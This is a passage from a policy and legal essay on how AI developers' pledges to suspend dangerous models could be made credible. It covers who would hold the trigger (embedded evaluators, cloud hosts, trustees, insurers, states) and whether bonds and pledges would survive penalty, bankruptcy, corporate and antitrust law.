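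A group of AI developers could easily copy the central pool and the repeat tests. For example, a second laboratory could rerun a random fifth of the first one's tests. Random assignment would be harder to copy because there are only a handful of leading AI developers and not many more teams able to test their models, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. An evaluator may also need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where that kind of learning is expensive.

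### The embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Since autumn 2026 Anthropic has let outside evaluators observe its work from inside the company. The first it named was Accenture, a consulting company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), a team led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack the models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards, and assess whether the models behave as intended. In October Anthropic added METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

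Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. This is far more access than outside testers used to get. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing a nearly finished model is not enough, because a model can do serious damage inside the company long before its release and because many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy. Under a suspension pledge, an evaluator inside the company might also notice that staff were still using a model it had supposedly switched off.

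METR relies mainly on donations and has not accepted money from AI companies, though it makes significant use of free access to their models. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, but says pooled or government money would be better. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Anthropic suspended the model behind Claude Code, Accenture's programmers would lose access to the tool. Anthropic's stated criteria for independence rule out evaluators that hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally, and Accenture's heavy use of Claude Code makes the operational criterion hard to meet.

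Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's $1 billion comes to $200 million a year, about a quarter of 1 percent of its October run rate. If every leading developer paid the same percentage of its own run rate into a common pool, evaluators could have similar resources without depending on any one developer. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding.

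The evaluators' announced duties include testing, checking whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, and reporting, but not stopping a model. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in certain sensitive categories, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

Anthropic used that right soon afterwards, when METR assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they relied on redacted evidence. A trigger holder could work under similar terms, because a custodian needs only a signed certificate. But if the developer disputed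 the certificate, the arbitrator would have to see all the evidence, so the pledge should guarantee that access.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The free model access METR receives is also worth a lot of money, since selling such access is the developers' main business. Most importantly, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators with the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners answer to the government, and a bank cannot remove them.

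METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic, which partly answers the worry about ties. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and publicly found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it objected to the sample size and wording of a survey Anthropic had relied on. This is good evidence that METR will report bad news, but the finding did not make Anthropic lose a main product. Gyges's point about revocable authority is stronger for a suspension pledge, because the pledge is hardly better than a bare promise if the developer can remove its trigger holder the week before a test.

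OpenAI offers its evaluators less. In November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four choices but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Apollo's six-person team will stay for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Goodfire mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. An evaluator that hopes to be bought by the company making the pledge would be a poor choice to certify that a trigger has been met.

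### Cloud hosts

A cloud host can stop a model faster than any evaluator, but it is often also an investor in the developer or a competitor. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27 percent of the company, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also sells AI products that compete with OpenAI's. Google has invested in Anthropic, agreed that month to supply it with up to a million AI chips, and competes with it with the Gemini models.

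In the earlier bond example, the cloud company would earn an extra $6 billion if the model kept running. If it also owned 27 percent of the developer, its share of the developer's $12 billion gain would add $3.2 billion. Even if it were certain to be caught and fined, the penalty for ignoring a stop order would have to exceed $9.2 billion to deter it. A host with a competing model might instead gain customers from a suspension and want one that wasn't justified. Having both interests would not make a host neutral. Outsiders cannot easily tell which interest is stronger, and the answer may change when the host releases a better model of its own.

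Companies do cut off rivals for commercial reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. An Anthropic executive said publicly that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

Cloud companies have also cut off customers over their conduct. In August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. On September 25 Microsoft announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. It relied on its own business records and did not look at the customer's files. A review it described in May had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, so Microsoft depended on journalists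 to learn how its servers were being used. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Dutch data center within days of the August article. A host under a suspension pledge would have to block such transfers before cutting off service.

The facts are less clear in the case of the International Criminal Court. The United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that he had switched to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later denied that the company had ever stopped serving the court. Both statements could be true if Khan lost his email account while the court kept its service, but Microsoft's statements did not make clear who decided to disconnect him. A pledge should require the host to keep a signed record of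 each order and of who carried it out. The court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German alternative.

Two other cases show that hosts can act quickly and that cutoffs can end in different ways. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, within days of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler returned about a month later with another host. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored its service within about a week.

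These cases show that hosts are technically able to cut off customers and are sometimes willing to. But none of these customers mattered much to its host financially, so the cases are weak evidence of how Microsoft would treat OpenAI, in which it has invested. A host that is also an investor should carry out suspension orders but have no part in deciding whether to issue them.

### Insurers, sureties and trustees

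A liability insurer is a better party than a surety to watch for danger. It pays when the model causes harm, so it has a reason to get a dangerous model switched off early and would lose little if the developer stopped a safe one by mistake. A surety, by contrast, pays when somebody certifies that the developer has broken its suspension pledge, so it has a reason to deny the breach.

But an insurer cares only about losses it might have to pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than any AI company could pay. An insurer providing $500 million of cover would lose the same amount whether a disaster cost $1 billion or $16 trillion.

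Friedman proposes making the other leading developers jointly pay whatever the responsible developer cannot. Each would owe a share based on how risky its business was, estimated from measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. This is meant to give developers a reason to watch one another. The developers might also set up a mutual insurer, which could offer better cover to members with stronger safety practices.

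Suppose a dangerous model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster during the 12 weeks, and that such a disaster would leave the other developers with $1 trillion to pay. Letting the model run would cost them $1 billion in expectation, so a mutual acting for them would have good reason to order a stop. It might still hesitate, because each member might hope for the same leniency if its own model were next. If it did order a stop, people might suspect the members of wanting a competitor's customers.

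Friedman addresses a different objection, that developers will take more risks if others share the bill. The simplest answer is to make the responsible developer pay all it can before others contribute, though Friedman acknowledges that bankrupting a developer could also interrupt its safety work. The proposal also depends on courts finding developers liable. It would make an insurer more alert to danger but would not by itself give anyone the power to suspend a model.

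A professional trustee is a more natural custodian. Its fee is small compared with a $20 billion bond, it has no product to protect, and its business depends on doing exactly what the documents require. It can't judge whether a model helps novices make pathogens, but it can check that two named laboratories signed a certificate. If it receives conflicting claims, it will probably ask a court what to do. That delay is tolerable when the trustee holds money, but if it holds a key needed to stop the model, the model keeps running while the court decides. A trustee should therefore hold a key to the model only under renewal-based authorization, where the model stops unless its permission to run is renewed.

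### Agencies, other states and international bodies

A national agency can have legal powers that private evaluators lack, such as the power to demand records, enter buildings and fine a company that refuses, and the company cannot dismiss it. Amodei now proposes that legislation on frontier AI require embedded evaluators, which would make them harder to remove than under a voluntary arrangement. But an agency answers to a government that may also buy the developer's models, want its tax revenue, or regard the developer as vital to national security. Government orders could also override a private holder.

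Another state is less exposed to that sort of domestic pressure. In January 1981 Algeria helped end the crisis in which Iran had held 52 Americans hostage for more than a year. The United States transferred almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran, the central bank released the money under the agreed terms. Algeria needed no technical expertise to confirm that 52 people had left the country. A pledge that relied on another state would work best with an equally visible trigger, such as an inspector's expulsion from a data center.

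The host country's foreign policy can also prevent a depositor from recovering a deposit. Venezuela kept about 31 tonnes of gold at the Bank of England. After Britain recognized the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as president in 2019, President Nicolás Maduro's government could not get the gold back, and the courts spent years considering who had the right to control it. Nobody accused Venezuela of breaking a promise about the gold. A developer or government that deposited chips abroad could lose access to them in the same way after an election in either country.

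International inspectors can be good at establishing facts, but the bodies they report to are slow to act on them. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported in November 2003 that Iran had repeatedly failed to meet its obligations to declare nuclear work. The agency's board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. A three-year delay would be far too long for an AI model that its developer might replace in six months. An international AI body could still be valuable if its inspectors' findings took effect without a vote.

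### Holders that never act

A trigger holder who wants to keep their job will tend to wait for another test before ordering a stop. If the stop turns out to be needless, hospitals that use the model will complain the same morning, and the developer can name the official who signed the order. If the holder leaves a dangerous model running, probably nothing will happen that week, and without a disaster nobody can prove that a stop was needed.

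American regulators left hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations open for too long in the 1980s, because closing them would have been embarrassing and the fund that insured their deposits couldn't afford it. Many of the associations took bigger risks in the hope of recovering, and the crisis eventually cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In 1991 Congress reduced the regulators' discretion. They must now close a bank, usually within 90 days, once its capital falls to 2 percent of its assets. A pledge can likewise oblige the holder to order a stop once the agreed evidence arrives. However, this works only if the evidence is a reliable sign of trouble, and capital wasn't one for Credit Suisse, which had enough of it when it collapsed.

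The Gujarat regulator also did little with the audits it received. Its staff thought them too inaccurate to use, and industry went to court to overturn the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator never followed up. Better audits would therefore need to be paired with a duty to act on them.

### Holders that extract concessions

The opposite danger is that the holder threatens to act when the conditions have not been met. If stopping a model costs its developer $1 billion a week, the developer would pay almost that much to avoid a one-week stop. The holder could ask for money, but a request that looked like ordinary business would be easier to hide. An evaluator might want a larger contract, a cloud company a longer one, and a government a new data center in a closely contested electoral district.

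Turkey had such power when Sweden applied to join NATO in 2022, because every existing member had to agree. It delayed approval until January 2024 while pressing Sweden to act against Kurdish groups and the United States to sell it F-16 fighter jets. The United States approved the sale within days of Turkey's ratification. A holder whose signature was essential to renewing a model's permit could bargain in the same way. Under a three-of-five rule, a single holder would lack that leverage because the other holders could renew the permit without it.

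A government can use the same kind of pressure without holding the bond or the trigger. In February 2026 the US Defense Department threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it dropped restrictions on military use of its models. Anthropic refused, and the department applied the label. The dispute wasn't about suspension, but the department would have had a much stronger threat if it had also held Anthropic's off-switch. Any state or agency with such a switch should be able to use it only with a certificate from someone it doesn't control.

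### Rules for the holder

One remedy is to share the power among several holders. Others concern how long holders serve, what they risk, and how the parties divide the work.

A holder should serve a fixed term, perhaps five years, with the whole budget paid into a pool at the start. The developer should not be able to remove the holder without proving misconduct to an arbitrator, and the contract should name a replacement in advance. The term should not be renewable, or the holder will spend its last year trying to please the developer. Gujarat's old audit rules show that limiting terms is not enough. They barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but a lenient firm could use its reputation to win business from other plants. An evaluator whose term with Anthropic is ending might similarly hope for work from OpenAI. The pool could prevent this by controlling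 all such assignments, or the contract could bar former holders from working for any developer in the scheme for two years.

Liability needs to apply to both kinds of mistake. Let *L* be what a holder must pay for a needless stop, *M* what it must pay for missing a real trigger, and *p* the chance, in its judgment, that the trigger has occurred. If it cares only about these payments, it will order a stop when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or

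*p* > *L*/(*L* + *M*).

If the developer can sue over needless stops and nobody can sue over missed triggers, *M* is zero and the holder will order a stop only if it is certain that the trigger has been met. If *L* is $10 million and *M* is $90 million, it will order one when the chance that the trigger has been met exceeds 10 percent. The amounts have to be small enough for the holder to pay, and somebody has to find its mistakes. Gujarat's auditors could in principle lose their certification for false reports, but the threat was weak when nobody repeated their readings. Random repeat tests would allow mistakes to be found and penalized without waiting for a disaster. A holder that deliberately gave a false certificate should lose much more than one that made an honest mistake.

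Finally, the party that finds the facts should not also act on them. An embedded evaluator could certify that the trigger has been met, a cloud host could switch off the machines, and a trustee could hold the bond. The evaluator could not then threaten to switch off the developer's machines itself, and the host could not stop a rival's model on its own judgment. The trustee would not have to understand either job. This works only if a valid certificate obliges the host and the trustee to act, since each could otherwise wait for the other. It also relies heavily on the evaluator, so two more evaluators, chosen and paid by the pool, should examine the same evidence, and any two of the three should be able to issue the certificate.

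## Whether courts would enforce these devices

Once two evaluators have signed a certificate of breach, a developer with $20 billion at stake will contest the forfeit. Its lawyers could argue that the forfeit is an unlawful penalty, that bankruptcy protects the money, that the board had no power to sign the pledge, or that the pledge was an illegal agreement among competitors. A state could refuse to pay, because no court can force it to.

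### Contract penalties

English and American courts refuse to enforce a contract term that merely punishes a breach. This is a problem for a forfeitable bond, which works by making a breach too expensive to be worthwhile.

The UK Supreme Court set the English test for penalties in *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015). A term is a penalty if it takes effect on a breach and costs the party in breach a sum "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the other party in performance. Talal El Makdessi had sold control of an advertising group and then competed with it, so he lost the unpaid part of the price, worth tens of millions of dollars. The court upheld the term. In a companion case it upheld an £85 charge on a driver who had overstayed in a free car park. The operator had lost nothing, but it had a legitimate interest in freeing up spaces. English courts can therefore enforce a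 term meant to deter a breach if the other party has a good enough reason to want that deterrent.

American courts look more closely at loss. Under section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, the parties may fix damages in advance if the amount is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. Under the same section, a court will enforce a penalty in a bond only up to the loss that the breach caused.

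The $20 billion bond in the earlier example fits this test badly. That figure is the developer's $12 billion gain divided by a 0.6 chance of losing the bond, and neither number measures anyone's loss. The bond exceeds the gain by $8 billion only because some breaches would go unpunished, and an American judge would probably call that excess a penalty.

The parties might still justify the sum by the danger. Suppose that running the suspended model for 12 weeks carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic costing $16 trillion. The expected loss is $16 billion, close to the size of the bond. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $160 million and the bond is 125 times too large. Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely. This helps the parties somewhat, since section 356 allows more room where loss is hard to prove, but it also makes their estimate easier for the developer's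 lawyers to challenge.

The developer should also make its promise to a public body, because whoever receives the promise should be the one who bears the loss from a breach. A charity that collects the bond loses nothing when the model keeps running, whereas a government health department might have to deal with a resulting pandemic. The contract should record how the parties estimated the harm. Forfeiting the bond week by week also helps, because the amount forfeited then grows with the length of the breach. The developer should forfeit much less for a late report than for running a dangerous model. The parties could also choose English law and keep the money in London.

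#### Letters of credit, conditional gifts and trusts

A standby letter of credit avoids the penalty rule at first, because the bank looks only at the certificate when deciding whether to pay. But the developer can then sue the beneficiary for a refund. The beneficiary holds the money during the lawsuit, which is valuable, but could still have to return it.

A conditional gift addresses the problem more thoroughly. The developer gives $20 billion to a trust for pandemic preparedness, on terms that the trustee will return the money if the developer suspends the model whenever the trigger occurs. The developer doesn't promise to suspend the model, so continuing to run it is not a breach, and the English rule applies only to terms that take effect on a breach. However, courts look at substance as well as wording, and might treat the arrangement as a disguised penalty. In 1993 the Privy Council,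 sitting as Jamaica's final court of appeal, ordered a seller of land to return a 25 percent deposit because the customary figure was 10 percent.

The gift also has a drawback, which is that nobody can ask a court to order a suspension the developer never promised. Courts will often order a party to stop doing something it promised not to do, and the penalty rule doesn't apply to such orders. A developer that ignored one would risk fines for contempt of court, which can grow daily. The parties may therefore have to choose between a safer forfeit and a promise that a court can enforce directly. For a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the enforceable promise is probably better, although a judge could still hesitate to order a suspension if hospitals depended on the model.

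A trust mainly keeps the money out of the developer's hands. It does not by itself avoid the penalty rule, since a court can examine the contract that funded it. Its terms need to name a real recipient, because American courts have refused to carry out instructions to destroy valuable property for no purpose and might also refuse to let a custodian burn the cash.

The strongest precedent for a large forfeit involves a statute. Rhode Island gave a railroad company certain rights on condition that it post a $100,000 bond and finish a line by 1872. The company went bankrupt without finishing it. In *Clark v. Barnard* (1883), the US Supreme Court let the state keep the whole sum without proving any loss, because the company had posted the bond in exchange for those rights and not as an estimate of damages. A legislature could likewise require a bond from any developer that wants a license to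 deploy its most capable models.

### Bankruptcy

When an American company files for bankruptcy, its property becomes part of an estate for its creditors, and an automatic stay stops most people from seizing it. If the developer has put its bond in a genuine escrow, the estate usually gets only the developer's right to recover the money if it keeps the pledge. But if the developer could withdraw the money at will, a court may treat all of it as the developer's own. A bank pays a letter of credit with its own money, so the payment is generally outside the estate.

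The creditors may try to undo the original deposit. They can often recover security that the company gave for an old debt in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy. They can also recover a transfer from the previous two years, and often four under state law, if the company was insolvent and received too little in return. The conditional gift best avoids the penalty rule, but it is the easiest structure for creditors to attack because a donor receives nothing in return.

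| Arrangement | Penalty rule | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Cash forfeited for breach | Exposed if the sum far exceeds the loss | Fairly safe in a genuine escrow funded early |
| Standby letter of credit | The bank pays first, and the developer may sue for a refund | Payment usually safe, though creditors may challenge the bank's collateral |
| Conditional gift in trust | Less exposed, unless a court sees a disguised penalty | Exposed if the developer was insolvent when it gave the money |
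| Bond required by statute | Safest | Fairly safe once posted |

Posting the bond at signing, while the developer is clearly solvent, also protects the bond from these challenges. The contract should record what the developer gets in return, such as a regulator's agreement to postpone a licensing rule.

A pledge could also require the model to stop, or make the bond payable, as soon as the developer becomes insolvent. This would be sensible because an insolvent company may dismiss its safety staff. But American bankruptcy law generally overrides terms that take away a company's rights because it has become insolvent. English judges apply a similar rule, with more exceptions for honest commercial arrangements. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, a New York bankruptcy judge refused in 2010 to enforce a clause that moved Lehman behind other investors in the queue for collateral.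 In 2011, the UK Supreme Court upheld the same kind of clause in the same deal.

It's safer to tie the trigger to the danger itself. A missed-report trigger could do this if the developer's weekly report had to show that the model's safeguards were staffed and working. That rule would also apply to a rich developer that had neglected its safeguards.

A bankrupt developer can also reject contracts under which both sides still have duties. The other party must then claim damages alongside the other creditors, which is of little use to someone who wanted a model switched off. A buyer of the weights from the estate might argue that it never agreed to the pledge. In *Mission Product v. Tempnology* (2019), the Supreme Court held that rejection does not take back rights the company has already granted. Besides the promise, the trigger holder should therefore have a property right where possible,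 such as a registered security interest in the weights.

The automatic stay in bankruptcy could delay a shutdown. A private host that switches off a bankrupt developer's machines under an old contract may be interfering with the estate, and should expect to ask the judge for permission first. A government agency can usually enforce a safety law without permission, but it cannot collect a money judgment without it. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not cancel a bankrupt company's radio licenses for missed payments on them, so an agency that refuses to renew a model's permit should cite the danger rather than a missed payment into the bond.

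### Directors' duties

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, and section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts the board in charge of a company's business. If three of five outsiders can switch off the main product, a shareholder might argue that the board has given away a power it had to keep.

A shareholder won a similar argument in 2024. The investment bank Moelis & Company had agreed with its founder, Ken Moelis, that the board would need his approval for many of its decisions. The Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's business cases, found that parts of the agreement gave the founder authority that the law reserves for the board, and declared those parts void (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*).

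The legislature responded that year with section 122(18), which lets a company agree with its current or prospective stockholders to restrict its own actions or to get someone's consent before taking them. According to Governance Intelligence, the agreement can include only terms that would be lawful in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document.

On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision. It held that the disputed terms were voidable, not void, because the company could lawfully have put them in its certificate. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, explain that a voidable act differs from a void one because a company can ratify it and a challenger can lose the right to attack it by waiting too long. The pension fund sued nine years after the agreement, which was too late. The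 court did not decide whether the terms were valid, and Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that it also avoided ruling on the substance of the new section.

A time limit on shareholder suits protects old agreements better than new ones. Hoggatt and colleagues report that the fund sued six years after the comparable time limit had expired, which implies a limit of about three years. A suspension pledge could easily be triggered for the first time within that period, while a shareholder could still sue.

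Section 122(18) may also not cover a suspension pledge, because the Delaware Code limits it to contracts with stockholders "in its or their capacity as such", and an independent laboratory or a cloud host may own no shares. A developer could give the laboratory one share, but nobody knows whether a court would accept that, and Anthropic's criteria for independent evaluators rule out shareholders. In April 2026 the Court of Chancery applied the section to contracts between the medical technology company Masimo and its founder and then chief executive, Joe Kiani. According to Mondaq, Kiani qualified because he had also been acting as a controlling stockholder. That reasoning would not obviously help an evaluator with one share.

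The trustee in the earlier example is a better candidate, because it would hold about 1.5 percent of the developer's shares as the bond. The developer could contract with the trustee not to restart a suspended model without the consent of a named laboratory, which would not need to own any shares itself.

Companies often accept limits on their future conduct in ordinary commercial contracts, such as loans. In the 2024 Moelis decision, the court distinguished these contracts from agreements about who governs the company. A hosting contract that suspends one named model after a defined test result looks commercial, but one that lets an outsider stop any product for any reason looks much more like a governance agreement.

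A developer could instead write the pledge into its certificate of incorporation. This needs a stockholder vote, which is hard to arrange once a company has gone public, but it gives the pledge the firmest legal basis. The company could also issue a special share whose holder must approve any amendment to the pledge, a safeguard that Anthropic's pause commitment lacked.

Directors can breach their duties of loyalty and care by signing a contract even when the company has the power to make it. The court in Kiani decided only where the parties should litigate, and left the company's claim of self-dealing to the California courts. A board that signs a suspension pledge should therefore record the risks it considered and why a credible pledge benefits the company. Anthropic and OpenAI have more freedom here than most companies because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must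 balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

The developer's lawyers may still ask for a fiduciary out, a clause common in merger agreements that releases directors from a promise if keeping it would violate their duties. A broad version in a suspension pledge would let the board decide, when the trigger occurred, whether stopping was good for the company, which would make the pledge little better than a bare promise.

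### Antitrust

A developer that binds only itself faces little antitrust risk. The risk is greater when rivals agree to stop together, but such an agreement would let each of them stop without falling behind the others.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are a classic example, and a coordinated pause is an agreement among competitors to stop supplying something. Felstead is writing about a pause in development, but switching off deployed models looks even more like a cut in output, because customers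 lose a product they already pay for.

Safety may not be an acceptable defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it contradicted the basic premise of antitrust law, that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. Few companies would want to rely on that sympathy without a precedent.

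#### Separate contracts with one auditor

The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. There is no agreement to challenge if each decides alone whether to stop, but there obviously is one if they all sign a single contract. Felstead considers coordinated pausing more defensible if each developer contracts separately with a shared auditor. Under that arrangement, no developer has promised its rivals anything, and each can say it hired the auditor to make its own product safer.

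A plaintiff could still ask why several competitors signed matching contracts. Courts have sometimes inferred an agreement among rivals that dealt only with a common partner and not with one another, particularly where each signed knowing that the others would. The riskiest term stops one developer's model because another's has failed a test. Felstead points out that this lets one firm's test result suppress another firm's output. Without that term, each model would stop only because of its own results. The contracts would then be much easier to defend, but they would no longer protect a careful developer from losing its customers to a rival with a similar model.

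Felstead calls this the real quagmire because the commitments, notice to the others, verification and penalties for cheating that make a pause work also help to prove that an agreement exists. For example, under the all-or-nothing rule that worked so well in the deposit experiments, a contract takes effect only after every rival has joined, which makes it nearly written proof of an agreement. A bond is just as damaging as evidence, because it shows exactly what each company expected to lose by competing.

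Courts won't enforce an illegal restraint of trade, so a developer that broke its pledge and kept its model running could try to save its bond by arguing that the pledge was unlawful. Rivals that had already stopped as pledged might then face a lawsuit from their customers.

#### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their models, and they want to represent other subscribers across the country. They sued even though nobody has suspended a model under a joint pledge.

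The evidence in the complaint is almost entirely public. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for coordination among the leading developers. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), the complaint treats approving posts by Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as acceptance of the proposal. The complaint also cites a working group that had allegedly met since July.

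In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs use the request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and their decision to go ahead as proof of intent. The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they also accept that each company may slow down on its own.

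The weakest part of the plaintiffs' case seems to be the harm. They say that subscribers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would under competition, but they concede that the effect has not yet reached the products. Publicly agreeing that progress should be slower also falls short of agreeing to take any specific action. A joint suspension pledge would strengthen future plaintiffs' case on both points, because they would have a signed contract and customers could show the day their service stopped.

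Antitrust law also triples the damages, and any company in a conspiracy can be made to pay the full amount. If customers proved losses of $2 billion, the total would be $6 billion. A one-in-five chance of paying all of it would add $1.2 billion to a developer's expected cost of a joint suspension.

The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is at an early stage. As of early October, the court had not certified a class, and the allegations were untested. The companies' responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the first case conference is set for December 23, 2026.

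#### For and against an exemption

Some people want Congress to remove the antitrust uncertainty. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Senators had tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill, according to a September report (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

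People who agree on little else have criticized the AI industry's request for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. The Trump administration has described it as digging a moat against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

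The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, surveyed antitrust specialists for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another worried that if agencies began weighing safety against competition, they would soon have to weigh every other social goal too. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks existing procedures leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

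Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results or agreeing on how to run the tests, but it is less suitable for a joint suspension. A business review letter does not bind private plaintiffs, such as those suing the four companies, and Felstead adds that federal enforcement decisions do not bind state attorneys general either. Developers that want to suspend their models together therefore have a good case for a narrow statute that covers only dangers an independent body has certified, requires public notice, and expires unless Congress renews it. It should not protect talks about prices or customers. Even with such a statute, the European Union could apply its own competition law to models sold there.

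### Pledges between states

A state can promise to suspend a dangerous model, but nobody can sue it as they would a company. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no police to enforce its rulings. In 1986 it ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully in supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed Security Council resolutions calling on it to comply.

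A party that wins a money award against a state may still be unable to collect it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal awarded former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion against Russia, and they have spent more than a decade looking for assets to seize. Much of what a state owns abroad is legally immune from seizure. In 2012 an investment fund with an unpaid claim against Argentina persuaded a court in Ghana to hold an Argentine naval training ship, but an international tribunal ordered its release two months later because warships are immune.

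A state should therefore place the assets it pledges as security in another country before any dispute begins, and waive its immunity over them in writing. The waiver matters because freezing assets is much easier than transferring them. Western governments froze around $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, then argued for years about whether they could legally confiscate the money.

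The settlement of the Iran hostage crisis shows both the strength and the limit of such a deposit. Besides the money released through Algeria, $1 billion went into a security account in the Netherlands to pay American companies and citizens who won claims against Iran before a special tribunal. Winners collected from the account even though the two governments were enemies. Iran had also promised to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million, but stopped doing so in the 1990s. In 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had breached this obligation, but could not make it pay.

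Money or chips that a host already holds are therefore much better security than a state's promise to add more. This weakens any plan to increase a state's bond as AI makes the state richer. A treaty could require large deposits from the start, or let the host keep everything already deposited if a state misses a payment.

### A statute instead of a contract

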